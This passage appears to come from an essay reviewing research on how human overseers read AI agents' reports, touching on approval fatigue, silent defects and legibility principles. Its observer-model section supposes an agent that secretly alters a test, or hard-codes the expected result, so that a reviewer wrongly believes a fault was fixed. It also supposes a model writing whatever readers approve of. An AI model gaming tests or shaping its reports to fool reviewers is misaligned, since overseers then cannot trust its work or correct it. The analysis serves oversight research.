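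Lack of time is one likely reason. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One said the pressure made them depend on the AI more and check its output less. The researchers also suggest that learning a new interface took attention away from editing, or that the links reassured some people and alarmed others.

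The study's design may also have contributed. The evidence links appeared on the AI's answers in a chat window, while people were editing a separate draft. To use the links to fix a doubtful sentence in the draft, someone had to ask the AI about it, read the marked-up answer and rewrite the sentence. Links on the draft itself might have led to more changes.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also counted edits without judging whether they were improvements, so we don't know how many changes people should have made or whether either interface led to texts with fewer mistakes. Someone who checks a sentence, finds it correct and leaves it alone has used the evidence well, but counts as relying on the AI. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the AI more tended to change less of the draft (the correlation was 0.57). With PaperTrail, the correlation was only 0.06. Perhaps people using PaperTrail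 judged each sentence separately instead of going by their general opinion of the AI, but with 26 participants this is a guess.

### Confident reviewers and hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is more relevant to overseers because it studies whether people notice faults. In a preliminary study with 12 people, users accepted plausible output without examining it thoroughly, and realised this only afterwards. In the main experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced a silent defect.

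People were often highly confident while missing silent defects. Some ran generic checks. Others never produced the evidence that would have exposed the problem, or misinterpreted it when they saw it. A longer record wouldn't help most of these people, because they would still have to decide which check to run and what the result meant.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents choose the form of their records to suit the task and the user. After building a program that processes data, for example, an agent could write a short file on the main steps, including how the program handles missing values. A user who knows the data can judge that decision at once, but might learn nothing about it from a list of passed tests. This depends on the agent picking out the decisions that matter, and it will probably leave out any that it doesn't recognise as questionable.

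### How much an overseer can read

The 760 tokens that Qwen3-4B wrote after it last changed its answer would take a person more than two minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If an agent made 30 such decisions in a task, the reader would spend over an hour on text that did not change the agent's answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does, and that approving such work without understanding it is meaningless.

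*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) reviews the hidden burdens of using AI in software engineering. Its sources most often discuss the effort of reviewing, repairing and integrating the AI's output. Some practitioners report that this can take more effort than the AI saved. The burden is small for routine code and grows with the complexity of the work. The review treats information overload from processing the AI's suggestions as a second burden on engineers.

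Overseers also read these records while trying to do something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user of an agent has to pursue her own goal, judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and foresee its consequences, all from a large and mixed stream of information. She often just approves one request after another and eventually stops paying close attention, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. The paper adds that a person in the loop helps only if she can see what is happening without relying on what the agent chooses to show her.

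*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) documents the kinds of oversight work developers do and the rules of thumb they have developed for when different kinds compete. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, it is still an open question how much communication a user can take before her judgement suffers.

### What carries over from robots

Under Dragan's formula, a robot gains nothing by exaggerating its movements when its goal is already obvious, such as when there is only one cup on the table. A language agent could follow the same rule by writing little about routine choices and more about those where several options were plausible. The models that Boppana and colleagues tested instead wrote at length about questions they had already settled.

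In the hallway experiments by Goyal and colleagues, people needed to know which side the robot would pass on, not where it was going. Similarly, a reviewer who already knows that an agent was fixing a login error gains little from a summary that repeats this, but she may need to know that the agent changed how long passwords remain valid.

Researchers in both fields have also learned to distrust participants' opinions. Distracted people moved more smoothly around a legible robot but didn't rate it any higher, while PaperTrail changed what people thought of an AI without changing how much of its text they kept. Measures of behaviour can also mislead if researchers choose the wrong ones. The number of defects someone finds is closer to what matters than the number of words she edits.

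Other lessons transfer less well to language agents. A robot that bends its path travels a little farther, and a person who is already watching it spends hardly any extra effort. A language agent can write another page with almost no effort, but the reader has to spend time on it. So while Dragan and Srinivasa limit how inefficient a robot's path can be, a useful limit for a language agent would be on how long its report takes to read.

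Unlike the arm that clears a table, a language agent may also have learned to write whatever its readers approve of. If so, a clear and persuasive report is partly evidence of what readers like.

The observer model is the hardest part to carry over to language agents. Dragan's observer chooses between two or three cups, and the formula divides all the probability among them. A code reviewer has no such complete list. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent fixed a fault properly and a 20% chance that it altered the test to hide the fault. The message "all tests pass" fits both, so it leaves her at 80%. Proof that the test file is unchanged rules out the second possibility and takes her to 100%. But if the agent wrote code that recognises the test and returns the expected result, a possibility she never considered, she would be certain of something false, and the report would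 still score as perfectly legible under the formula.

### What the principle of legibility asks of developers

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One of them, legibility, is that people who run, use or are affected by an agent should be able to understand its plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning steps. Another, auditability, requires that someone can reconstruct what the agent did. Legibility goes further, because even a complete log may be incomprehensible.

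Under the principle, developers should build interfaces that explain the agent's decisions instead of just listing its actions. These interfaces should summarise the plan, record how the agent used its tools, and indicate whether it followed the rules. Organisations that deploy an agent should decide which consequential decisions to flag to users as they happen. Immediate flags are sensible because a warning in a log is of little use to someone who reads it after the agent has deleted her files.

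An overseer can rely on some parts of such an account more than others. The software that runs the tools can record which ones the agent used, so that record doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. The model usually writes the plan summary and the reasoning itself. Datta and colleagues' results suggest that when this text explains the choice of a tool, the model would usually have made the same choice without the text. Developers could help by labelling which statements come from the software and which from the model.

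Developers could also test the whole interface before relying on it, because a fluent account might satisfy the principle and make reviewers more confident without helping them find more mistakes. In a test modeled on *Looks Fine to Me*, developers would give reviewers some work with silent defects and count how many they catch with and without the interface.
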